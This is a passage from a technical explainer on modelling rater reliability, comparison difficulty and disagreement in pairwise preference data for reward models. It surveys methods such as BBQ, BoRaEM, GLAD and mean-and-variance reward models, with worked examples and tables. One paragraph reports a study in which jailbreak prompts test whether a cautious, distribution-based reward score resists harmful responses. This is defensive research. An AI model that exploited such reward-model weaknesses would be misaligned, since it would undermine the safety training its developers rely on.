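new q = (sum of weights + 9) / (number of votes + 10)

The Beta prior acts like ten extra votes, nine of which were real judgments. The weights of the 40 votes sum to 29.4, so the new q is (29.4 + 9)/(40 + 10) = 38.4/50, or about 0.77.

The same step updates the responses. A's new strength is

new λ_A = (weighted wins of A + 4) / (Σ weighted comparisons / (λ_A + λ_opponent) + 0.1)

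where the sum runs over A's opponents and uses the old strengths. A vote with a weight of 0.29 counts as 0.29 of a win and 0.29 of a comparison. With the new strengths and reliabilities, the algorithm returns to the expectation step. No cycle can make the fit worse, and Aczel and colleagues stop when no response's score moves by more than one Elo point. The result may still be a local optimum, and it is a single set of best values, so the error bars need a separate calculation.

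If the strengths stayed fixed, this rater's q would settle at 0.72. Without the prior it would settle at 0.56, since someone who guesses on 44% of comparisons picks a 95% favourite three times in four. With ten times as many votes in the same proportions, the prior would matter much less, and q would settle at 0.58. By contrast, the 20 raters who split 14 to 6 cast only one vote each. BBQ's priors leave all of them with a q of about 0.90, whichever way they voted, because one vote gives almost no information about a person's reliability.

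Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, apply EM to the slope formula, with a method called BoRaEM. A slope model contains no coin toss whose outcome the algorithm could infer. Shejole and colleagues instead attach to each vote a hidden variable from the Pólya-Gamma distribution, which has a convenient property: once its value is known, the log-probability of the vote is a quadratic function of a × d, and quadratic functions are easy to maximise. The expectation step replaces the hidden variable with its average,

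κ = tanh(a d/2) / (2 a d)

which is 1/4 when a × d is 0 and falls as it grows. The maximization step sets the rater's slope to

new a = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²)

where d_i is the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the one the rater rejected. Votes against the current scores make the numerator smaller, and enough of them make the slope negative. For the rater with 30 votes for 95% favourites and 10 against, a starting slope of 1 falls to 0.56, then 0.41, then 0.38, and approaches 0.37. The method then solves a set of linear equations for the scores. It also rescales the scores after each cycle, because doubling every score and halving every slope would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

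### Tests on images, faces and chatbots

Aczel and colleagues compared BBQ with Google's implementation of Crowd-BT and with Bayes-BT, a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry that treats all raters alike. The most informative of their six datasets has 4,074 choices by 112 people, who judged which of two compressed images looked more like the original. Fifty of the raters had passed checks of their colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display, and the other 62 were unscreened. Aczel and colleagues resampled the raters at random 10,000 times and counted how often each method ranked first the same compression system that topped the official leaderboard of a 2024 image-compression challenge.

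| Raters | Bayes-BT | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 screened | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| 62 unscreened | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% |
| All 112 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% |

Modelling the raters made little difference when they were good, but when they varied in quality it helped a lot in finding the winner and hardly at all with the rest of the ranking. With all 112 raters, Kendall's tau (a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings) was about 0.92 for every method.

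Some of the improvement may have little to do with raters. To test how much the priors matter, Aczel and colleagues raised the shape of the Gamma prior from 5 to 100, which pulls the strengths closer together. On the full image dataset, this raised Bayes-BT's success rate from 76.9% to 99.5% without any rater terms, although Kendall's tau fell from 0.92 to 0.90. On a smaller image dataset, the same change raised Bayes-BT's success rate from 56.5% to 72.0%, still short of the 77.5% that BBQ reached with the original prior. Guessing and flipping are the same formula for any rater who does better than chance, so differences in priors and fitting are a likelier cause of BBQ's lead over Crowd-BT than the choice between them, especially since the crowd raters averaged fewer than 40 votes each.

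Aczel and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. Two of the three, Aczel and Theis, worked at Mabyduck, whose services include ranking and rater evaluation based on Bradley–Terry models. Mabyduck also funded the user study that produced the 112-rater dataset, where BBQ's advantage was largest.

Leaderboards are themselves based on people's judgments, but Shejole and colleagues had two datasets with independent correct answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 raters made 250,249 judgments about which of two photographed people was older, and the researchers knew the real ages. In the other, 624 raters compared the difficulty of reading passages that had standard reading levels. The percentages below are the share of pairs that each method ordered correctly.

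| Method | Formula | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | No rater term | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Crowd-BT | Flipping | 79.2% | 70.0% |
| HBTL | Slope | 79.2% | 69.5% |
| BoRaEM | Slope | 79.2% | 69.6% |

HBTL and BoRaEM scored nearly the same, as expected from their shared formula. BoRaEM's advantage is speed. It took 7 seconds on the face data, compared with 83 for HBTL. Neither the slope formula nor the flipping formula performed best on both datasets. The gains on FaceAge were small, probably because its creators had already removed raters who failed easy test questions.

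Shejole and colleagues then put bad raters back in. They added simulated people who clicked at random, always chose the same side of the screen, or reversed the right answer, making up as much as 44% of the pool. The ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking deteriorated sharply, while the slope models held up best and Crowd-BT came next. A rater model is therefore useful partly as protection against bad raters, since it helps a little on clean data and much more when there are many of them. However, in simulations with few votes and no hostile raters, the methods with rater terms lost some accuracy because they had more parameters to estimate from the same data.

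Evidence from votes on chatbots is more limited, because few members of the public vote often enough. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models, with votes from about 13,000 internet addresses. After the researchers excluded everyone with fewer than 50 votes, 42 raters and 4,321 votes remained. Adding a slope for each rater lowered the mean squared error in predicting votes from 0.123 to 0.121 and raised the chance of ranking a random win above a random loss from 0.750 to 0.758. Both changes are about the size of the reported margins of error. The slopes were more useful when the researchers deliberately corrupted the votes of some raters. Flagging everyone with a negative slope identified the corrupted raters with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms,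 of about 90%.

AI judges are better suited to the method, since a developer can ask each one for thousands of votes. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that these judges differ in how well they detect small differences in quality but rarely reverse their answers, so flipping is the wrong way to describe them. They fitted a slope for each of ten AI judges comparing 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally.

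### Are the error bars right?

Xu and colleagues also tested whether modelling the judges gives accurate margins of error. They simulated judges with different slopes, generated 500 datasets for each setting, and checked how often a 95% interval contained the true score. When the model included judge slopes, the intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. With ordinary Bradley–Terry they contained it too rarely, and the problem got worse as the number of votes increased. The way the ordinary model averages over judges leaves the scores slightly wrong, and more votes narrow the intervals without correcting this error.

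In the same simulations, the judge-aware intervals were also shorter than the ordinary ones. Xu and colleagues report a similar result for the real chatbots, where the average width was 0.264 with slopes and 0.278 without, but the two fits put their scores on different scales. The best and worst chatbots were 1.31 apart with slopes and 1.93 apart without, so the average interval covered 20% of the range with slopes and 14% without. Relative to the range, modelling the judges increased the uncertainty by about 40%. The uncertainty was especially large at the top of the ranking. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, but its lead over Claude-v1 was 0.003, and its interval ran from 0.52 to 0.94.

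BBQ's calibration test was narrower. Aczel and colleagues simulated two equally good items, with 50 coin-flip votes from each rater, and counted how often a method's 99% intervals for the two items failed to overlap, which should happen about 1% of the time. The rate was slightly below 1% for BBQ and Crowd-BT and about 0.1% for Bayes-BT, so Bayes-BT's intervals were too wide. (Crowd-BT's intervals used 3.29 standard errors, which is the multiplier for a 99.9% normal interval, not a 99% one.) The test shows that BBQ rarely finds a difference where none exists. It doesn't show whether the intervals are the right width when one item is better and the raters vary in quality, as in real preference data.

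### When the careful rater is the outlier

All of these models define a good rater as one whose votes fit the estimated scores, which themselves come from all the raters' votes. Liu, Li and colleagues prove that in the slope model, if two raters judged the same comparisons, the one with the higher slope agrees better with the fitted ranking. Even the direction of the ranking depends on an assumption about the raters. Liu, Li and colleagues require the slopes to add up to 1, on the grounds that most raters vote responsibly. When they dropped this requirement and ran the fit from five random starting points, two runs produced one ranking and three produced its exact reverse.

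A careful rater with unusual views can look like a careless one. Suppose a rater casts 40 votes on comparisons where the crowd has a clear favourite. The rater agrees with the crowd on 20 comparisons about facts but disagrees on 20 about style, because the crowd likes short answers and this rater likes thorough ones. The rater would vote the same way if asked again. Yet the fitted slope is 0, the same as for someone who clicked at random, and without a prior the fitted q is also 0. BBQ's prior would keep q at about 0.46 after 40 votes, but more votes of the same kind would lower it.

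If the rater disagrees with the crowd on 30 of the 40, the slope becomes negative, which is worse because a slope model then treats the rater as someone who reverses the right answer. Each of their votes for B raises the estimated score of A. BBQ can only ignore a dissenter, while HBTL, BoRaEM and Crowd-BT can count a dissenter's votes for the other side. This is useful against sabotage but a poor way to treat a minority. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that a document most users like may appeal less to some users who are neither spammers nor malicious. If most disagreement in preference data comes from differences in taste, as Zhang and colleagues found in two public datasets, many raters with low estimated reliability may be people of this kind.

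A bias that most raters share can make careful raters look unreliable. Suppose nine raters in ten pick the longer answer without checking it, and the tenth reads both. The fitted scores will then mostly measure length, so the nine will have high slopes and the tenth will have a low one. Recruiting more raters from the same pool would narrow the posterior without correcting the error.

How much the objection matters depends on the question raters are answering. On FaceAge, where a person's age is a fact and most raters were trying to get it right, giving less influence to people who disagreed with the crowd brought the ranking slightly closer to the truth. Aczel and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.72, among the unscreened raters, between a rater's estimated q and that rater's agreement with the final ranking, which they take as a sign that the model identifies reliable people. This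 evidence is weaker, because the model computes q from almost the same agreement, so a high correlation was nearly guaranteed. The fact that several of the lowest q values belonged to unscreened raters is better evidence, because the eyesight test used for screening doesn't depend on how anyone voted.

### Bringing in evidence from outside the votes

Gold questions are comparisons with known answers, so they can test a rater without relying on other raters' choices. For FaceAge, these were pairs of people with a large difference in age. Such easy questions expose guessers well, but they can't show whether a rater notices small differences. Gold questions also cost money, and Shejole and colleagues object that many projects have no trustworthy set of answers. They criticize the original Crowd-BT for needing one to choose its starting values.

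Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *E3mo-Bench*, build known answers into the model itself. They wanted to score video clips for emotional qualities, such as how pleasant or intense the feelings in them were. Fifteen volunteers first rated each of 400 clips on numerical scales, and the researchers kept the 383 clips with high agreement as anchors. They then collected 35,639 pairwise votes to place 2,141 other clips, and set aside about 30% of the comparisons to match a new clip with an anchor. Their model is a guessing mixture that allows ties, so a guess has three possible outcomes:

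P(outcome) = q_j × P(outcome given the gap) + (1 − q_j)/3

The anchors' scores stay fixed while the model estimates everything else, which limits how far a careless group of raters can move the scale. Gao and colleagues put its cost at about 60% of the cost of conventional ratings. But the anchors' scores are averages from a panel, and the researchers left out the clips on which the panel disagreed. A rater whose emotional reactions are sincere but unusual would still get a low q. On matters of taste, the answer to a gold question only reflects the taste the developer chose as the standard.

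Another approach is to name the suspected bias and give it a term of its own. Bugakova and colleagues do this in Factor-BT, which replaces the coin toss of the guessing model with a habit. With screen position as the only habit, the formula is

P(rater j prefers A) = g_j σ(d) + (1 − g_j) σ(b_j x)

where g_j is the chance that the rater answers from the content, x is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and b_j is the strength of the rater's preference for the left. Suppose g is 0.6, b is 3 and the two responses are equally good. The rater picks the left-hand response 68% of the time. When the rater does pick the right-hand one, the probability that the vote was a real judgment is 0.94, and for a vote on the left it is only 0.44. A guessing model with q = 0.6 would give both votes a weight of 0.6. Factor-BT thus recovers information from people whom other models would write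 off as partly random.

This method can correct even a bias that every rater shares, provided that the developer shuffles the responses' positions so that better ones don't appear more often on one side. Length bias is harder to correct because the developer can't shuffle length independently of content, and a longer answer is sometimes better because it is longer. The analyst also has to think of a bias in advance to correct it.

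BARP, short for Bias-Aware Ranking from Pairwise comparisons, deals with favouritism towards groups of items. Ferrara and colleagues published it in 2024, and it adds a personal bonus to the score of any item from a given group:

P(rater j prefers A) = σ(d + θ_j (G_A − G_B))

where G is 1 for items in the group and 0 for the rest. In preference data the group might be all responses written in a formal tone. If some raters favour formal responses and others don't, the votes reveal the difference between them. But if every rater gives formal responses the same bonus, the votes look exactly as they would if formal responses were better. BARP also has no term for carelessness, and in the tests by Shejole and colleagues its rankings deteriorated along with those of ordinary Bradley–Terry as bad raters joined the pool.

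A rater may also be reliable on most questions and predictably wrong on a few. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore attach the slope to each vote and not to each person. An AI judge looks at the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias such as the gambler's fallacy. The slope for that vote is

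a = σ(k(t − D))

where t is the level of suspicion at which the slope has fallen to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. A person who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps a high slope, and one who falls into it gets a low slope.

Estimating reliability can work even when most labels are wrong. Horter and colleagues built training data from questions designed to trigger biases, and labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A language model trained on these labels with a fixed slope gave the correct answer less than 2% of the time on the larger of their two question sets. When the slope varied by vote, the model was correct 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training on these labels.

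This method replaces the crowd's opinion with the AI judge's. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer, and they limit the method to errors that psychologists have documented for decades. Because the slope depends on which response the rater chose, the probabilities of the two possible votes no longer add up to 1, as a Bayesian analysis requires. With a gap of 1 and slopes of 0.9 for a vote for A and 0.1 for a vote for B, they add up to 1.19. The slopes therefore work as weights on the votes, and the analyst can't read a margin of error from the fitted model in the usual way. The results also depend on how well the judge recognises each bias. Compared with a fixed slope, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point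 for the four types where it did little better than chance.

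## Close, hard and contested comparisons

The same careful raters may agree on one comparison and split evenly on the next. Slopes and guessing rates describe raters, so they can't explain this difference, which must come from the comparisons. A comparison is close when its two responses are almost equally good. It is hard when one response is much better but most people can't see why, as when the other has a subtle error in a long proof. It is contested when people understand both responses but want different things.

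The Bradley–Terry model already covers closeness, through a small reward gap d. Hardness needs a second quantity, the comparison's clarity w, which multiplies the gap for every rater:

P(rater j prefers A) = σ(a_j × w × d)

A contested comparison needs a distribution of gaps across people in place of a single d. With suitable values, and a slope of 1 for every rater, each model predicts a 70% share for A:

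| Comparison | Values that predict 70% for A | What would change the split |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Gap 0.85, clarity 1 | Different responses |
| Hard | Gap 4.25, clarity 0.2 | More time, better tools or more expert raters |
| Contested | Average gap 1, standard deviation across people 1 | A different mix of people |

If a developer treats a hard comparison between a sound proof and a flawed one as a close comparison, the reward model will learn to score the flawed proof almost as high as the sound one.

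### Clarity without an answer key

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, proposed a model of clarity in 2009 for images that strangers label over the internet. Their model, GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties), sets

P(rater j gives the right answer) = σ(a_j × w)

Here a_j is the rater's ability, which acts as a slope and can be negative, while w is always positive. When w is close to zero, even the best rater is right only about half the time. The idea comes from test theory, but GLAD must also infer the right answers. GLAD has no separate term for the reward gap, so in a comparison w reflects both the size of the gap and how easily people can see it. As a result, GLAD can't distinguish a close comparison from a hard one.

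GLAD estimates answers, abilities and clarities together, using the same EM algorithm as the rater models. If A and B start out equally likely to be better, the log-odds that A is better are

w × (total ability of raters who chose A − total ability of raters who chose B)

Suppose an expert with ability 2 picks A and two raters with ability 0.5 each pick B. The expert's ability exceeds the raters' combined ability by 1, so the probability that A is better is 95% at w = 3, 73% at w = 1 and 55% at w = 0.2. The expert's dissent counts for much more on a clear comparison than on an obscure one.

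Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles, which 20 online raters sorted into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, and majority vote matched them on 72%. In a simulation where half of the images were hard, GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates the raters' error rates but not the difficulty of each image, got 8.4% wrong, and majority vote got 11.2% wrong.

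Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* that GLAD also assumes a rater is equally accurate whichever answer is right. This assumption does little harm when the developer shuffles the positions of the responses in a comparison, because "A" and "B" are then arbitrary names. It matters more for a label like "harmful", because a rater may easily recognise harmless text but miss much of the harmful text.

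A bigger problem for preference data is that GLAD infers clarity only from the votes, so it can learn very little about a comparison with one vote. Lefort, Charlier and colleagues (2022), in *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin*, also use the item's content. They train a neural network on the items and the raters' labels, and record throughout training how far the network's score for each label exceeds its score for the strongest alternative. They average this margin over raters, giving reliable raters more weight, and a low average marks an ambiguous item. The measure remains useful when votes are scarce. They then drop the most ambiguous items before training the final model. This makes sense for a photograph too unclear to show what is in it, but in preference data the same filter could remove comparisons on which people sincerely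 differ.

### When there is no single right answer

GLAD attributes all disagreement to raters who miss the right answer. *Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* (Fedorova, Gusev and Serdyukov, 2019) shows the consequences when an item has no single right answer. Suppose 210 raters are each right 80% of the time, and 110 choose A while 100 choose B. Under the one-answer assumption, the ten-vote lead makes the odds in favour of A (0.8/0.2)^10, or about a million to one. Yet if A were right, about 168 raters would be expected to choose it, and 110 is ten standard deviations below that.

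Fedorova and colleagues replace the single answer with a latent distribution. Each time a rater looks at an item, the model draws a personal answer, which is A with probability p. The rater then reports that answer correctly 80% of the time, so

P(vote for A) = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)

Setting this equal to 110/210 gives p = 0.54, which describes an almost evenly divided population. For the 14-to-6 vote, the one-answer model gives odds of about 65,000 to one in favour of A. The latent-distribution model estimates that 83% of people prefer A and that some of the votes for B were mistakes.

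GLAD can avoid the extreme certainty by lowering the clarity w. With its original prior on w, and abilities that make every rater 80% accurate at w = 1, it fits the 210 votes with a w of about 0.2 and a 94% chance that A is right. This fit attributes the split to raters having trouble seeing the right answer, when they actually prefer different answers.

Fedorova and colleagues compared GLAD with a latent-distribution version of the same model on seven sets of crowdsourced labels. Each version picked the correct label more often on three datasets, and they tied on the seventh. The latent-distribution version gave better probabilities on five of the seven, as judged by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. On the smile photographs, its log loss was 0.75, against 2.07 for GLAD. The test scored both versions against a single correct label, so it shows that the new version is less overconfident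 but doesn't show that p matches a real division of opinion. The new version also draws a new personal answer each time someone views an item, so it can't tell a person with settled tastes from one whose answers vary.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

A standard reward model gives each response a single score for everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what that score measures when people disagree. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, or a momentary lapse.

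In their example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and its developer asks users whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while the other 20% value it at +10. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so including the information does more good than harm. But the answer without it wins 80% of the votes, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

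Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited votes and every pair of responses equally likely to come up, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a well-known voting rule that scores each response by its average share of votes against the others. This rule can give odd results. If 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its votes against each rival, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts B first and predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. If C, which no rater ranks first, were removed, A would come first.

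The supporters of A could make it come first by falsely ranking B last, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand the system have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response. The two rankings can differ when a response matters far more to some people than to others, because a vote records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from votes alone. They don't treat average utility as the obvious goal, because giving weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students but could also let the people with the most extreme views decide.

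### Reward models with a variance

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each response a distribution of rewards. Their mean-and-variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

The formula has the same form as TrueSkill's, but the network predicts the spread from the text, so it differs between responses. The spread describes variation across hidden contexts and doesn't shrink as votes accumulate, so it is not epistemic uncertainty. A second version, the categorical model, gives a probability to each of a fixed set of possible rewards.

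Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise the effect of hidden context with a measure called r². It is the variance of the mean rewards across responses, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. A value of 1 means that the response text accounts for all the variation in reward. They tested the measure on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 when trained on the helpfulness votes alone and 0.77 when trained on the harmlessness votes alone. When they pooled the votes without recording which instruction applied, r² fell to 0.53.

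The distribution also lets a developer be cautious by scoring each response near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the pooled votes preferred the harmful response to a safe one 25% of the time. Using the first percentile of the categorical distribution as the score reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness votes fell from 68% to 66%.

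In this test, the researchers knew what the hidden context was. In other data, a large variance might mean that people want different things or that the response is hard to judge, since momentary errors also count as hidden context. Votes alone can't in general determine both the means and the variances.

### Votes that fit no single scale

Hard comparisons cause a different problem when some are harder than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the idea that raters have limited attention and that some differences take more of it to notice. The log-odds of a vote for A are then

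η + w × d

where d is the gap that a rater would see after full deliberation, w is the attention multiplier, which plays the part of clarity, and η is a default such as a habit of choosing the first response. (Xing writes w as β.) If w is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, Bradley–Terry recovers the right rewards up to a change of scale. If w varies from pair to pair, there is generally no set of rewards that fits the votes.

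One of Xing's examples has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The votes might look like this:

| Comparison | True gap | Clarity | Log-odds | Votes for the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

The majority prefers the better item in all three pairs. But on a single reward scale, the log-odds for A over C would have to equal the sum of those for A over B and B over C, which is 2.4, and they are only 0.4. If all three pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A because B has the higher Borda count. B wins 64% of its votes on average and A only 60%, because B's advantage over C is so easy to see.

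This is the basis of Xing's cycle test, which adds up the log-odds around a loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A, reversing the sign for any comparison taken backwards. One reward scale can reproduce the vote shares exactly if and only if every loop adds up to zero. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0.

Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as an item. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single scale could represent it. Sampling noise alone would produce a cyclic share of 2.5% on average, and one as large as 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The misfit is real but small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates that the best single scale loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote.

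Failing the test doesn't prove that attention is the cause. Xing cautions that pooling votes across prompts and raters can also create cycles. The 60% and 40% factions who disagreed about A, B and C would fail the test together, although each faction judges with perfect clarity. Careless guessing can also cause a failure. If everyone guesses half the time and three responses are spaced one unit apart, the log-odds are 0.47 for each neighbouring pair, but 0.80 for the outer pair instead of the 0.94 needed to pass. Passing the test doesn't prove that the rewards are right either, since a fixed bonus for familiar formatting cancels out around every loop. Many preference datasets can't be tested this way. HelpSteer2, for example, has only two responses per prompt, so it contains no loops.

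Low clarity also makes votes less informative. Xing shows that when clarity is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to learn which response is better. When clarity is zero, the votes may keep splitting evenly without revealing anything about the gap.

### Why raters split on two public datasets

Most of the evidence about which kind of disagreement is common comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters said which response they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, the researchers treated a one-point difference between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of 0.268 for MultiPref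 and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues call preferences diverging when raters favoured different responses and at least one rater's preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. To find out why, they read samples of these comparisons and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. Many comparisons fell into more than one category, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

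| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
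| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in a response | 14% | 24% |

By their count, more than 75% of the disagreement involves matters such as length, complexity or how to interpret an unclear prompt, so they attribute most of it to individual preferences.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and didn't ask the raters for their reasons. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so someone looking for a cause will usually find one. The researchers don't report a sample of comparisons on which all raters agreed, which would have shown how often the same differences cause no disagreement. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new comparisons from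 each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

The categories also don't include careless rating. If a rater had chosen at random between a short answer and a long one, the comparison would have been classed under "length". The "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, so some of these comparisons are hard rather than contested.

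A modest amount of carelessness could produce as many splits as MultiPref contains. Suppose every comparison had an obvious winner and each rater picked the wrong response 12% of the time, perhaps by guessing on 24% of comparisons. Leaving ties aside, four raters would still fail to agree on about 40% of comparisons. But only about 7% would split two against two, so evenly divided votes are better evidence of real disagreement than three-to-one votes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) similarly look for sincere disagreement by keeping only items on which at least two raters dissent from the majority.

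Some of Zhang and colleagues' other results count against the view that carelessness explains all the disagreement. Of the 178 diverging comparisons in their MultiPref test set, 74 had significant preferences on both sides. A model could also predict from the text, somewhat better than chance, which comparisons would divide people, whereas random clicking would affect all comparisons alike. But close and hard comparisons should be predictable from the text too. The study makes a good case that taste plays a large part in disagreement, but it doesn't establish that taste accounts for most of it.

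Its findings about reward models depend less on the causes. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with all the individual votes. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

| Test comparisons | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
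|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Diverging | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Diverging, significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The models were nearly as decisive on contested comparisons as on agreed ones, and on MultiPref sometimes more so. Training on all the votes lowered their confidence on both groups but did not separate the two. One such model gave a prediction of 0.66 when raters split three to one or two to two, which is reasonable, but it gave 0.67 when raters were unanimous.

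Zhang and colleagues then trained their own mean-and-variance models. Unlike the earlier version, these learn from the full set of votes, including ties and the strength of each preference, and account for the way one person tends to give similar responses similar rewards. The researchers evaluated the models using AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random diverging comparison as more divisive than a random agreed one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

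Standard models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. The new mean-and-variance model scored 0.62 and 0.58 without losing accuracy in predicting preferences. The original version from Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 and 0.57, but its accuracy on MultiPref fell from 66% to 53%. The best score was 0.65, from a model that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point scores. This model scored about 0.17 higher than the standard one but still put more than a third of such pairs in the wrong order. The new models also learned from richer labels, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from predicting the spread.

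AI judges also tend to pick a side. One judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 74% of MultiPref comparisons where annotators diverged and 73% of those where they agreed. Ni and colleagues found that training on problems with one checkable answer may worsen this tendency. On items that sharply divided people, including some from HelpSteer2, reasoning models trained this way came closer to the human split than ordinary chat models in only 18% of tests under matched conditions.

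## What votes alone cannot separate

Suppose a rater judges the same comparison afresh many times and picks response A 73% of the time. A slope of 1 and a reward gap of 1 would produce that share, because σ(1 × 1) = 0.73. So would a slope of 0.5 and a gap of 2, or a slope of 0.1 and a gap of 10. All these pairs give every possible series of votes the same probability, so no number of votes can distinguish between them. More votes would narrow the estimate of the product of slope and gap, to within about 0.14 either way after 1,000 votes and 0.014 after 100,000, but the gap itself could still be almost anything.

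Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value. Here the product a × d is identifiable, but the slope a and the gap d are not identifiable separately. Uncertainty about the gap is epistemic, but more votes of the same kind cannot remove it.

### Relative slopes and the common scale

Votes are more informative when several raters judge the same comparisons. The table shows how often each of two raters would pick the better response in each of two comparisons, with log-odds in brackets.

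| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 73% (1.0) | 88% (2.0) |
| Rater 2 | 62% (0.5) | 73% (1.0) |

Slopes of 1 and 0.5 with gaps of 1 and 2 fit these figures, and so do slopes of 2 and 1 with gaps of 0.5 and 1. In every solution, however, rater 1's slope is twice rater 2's, and the gap in comparison 2 is twice the gap in comparison 1. The relative slopes and gaps are therefore identifiable, but their common scale is not.

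The ordinary Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by setting every slope to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity in games, where an analyst tries to infer what players want from how they play. A consistent player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic player with a lot at stake. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming a value for the overall size of the rewards. If the true size is 5 and the analyst assumes 1, the estimated rewards and the estimated randomness are both a fifth of their true values, but the relative importance of the rewards is still right.

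An unknown common scale is often harmless in a reward model. Developers usually train an AI to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight of the penalty, which developers tune anyway. A scale that differs between parts of the dataset is a problem, because no single penalty weight can correct it.

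### Designs that leave raters unconnected

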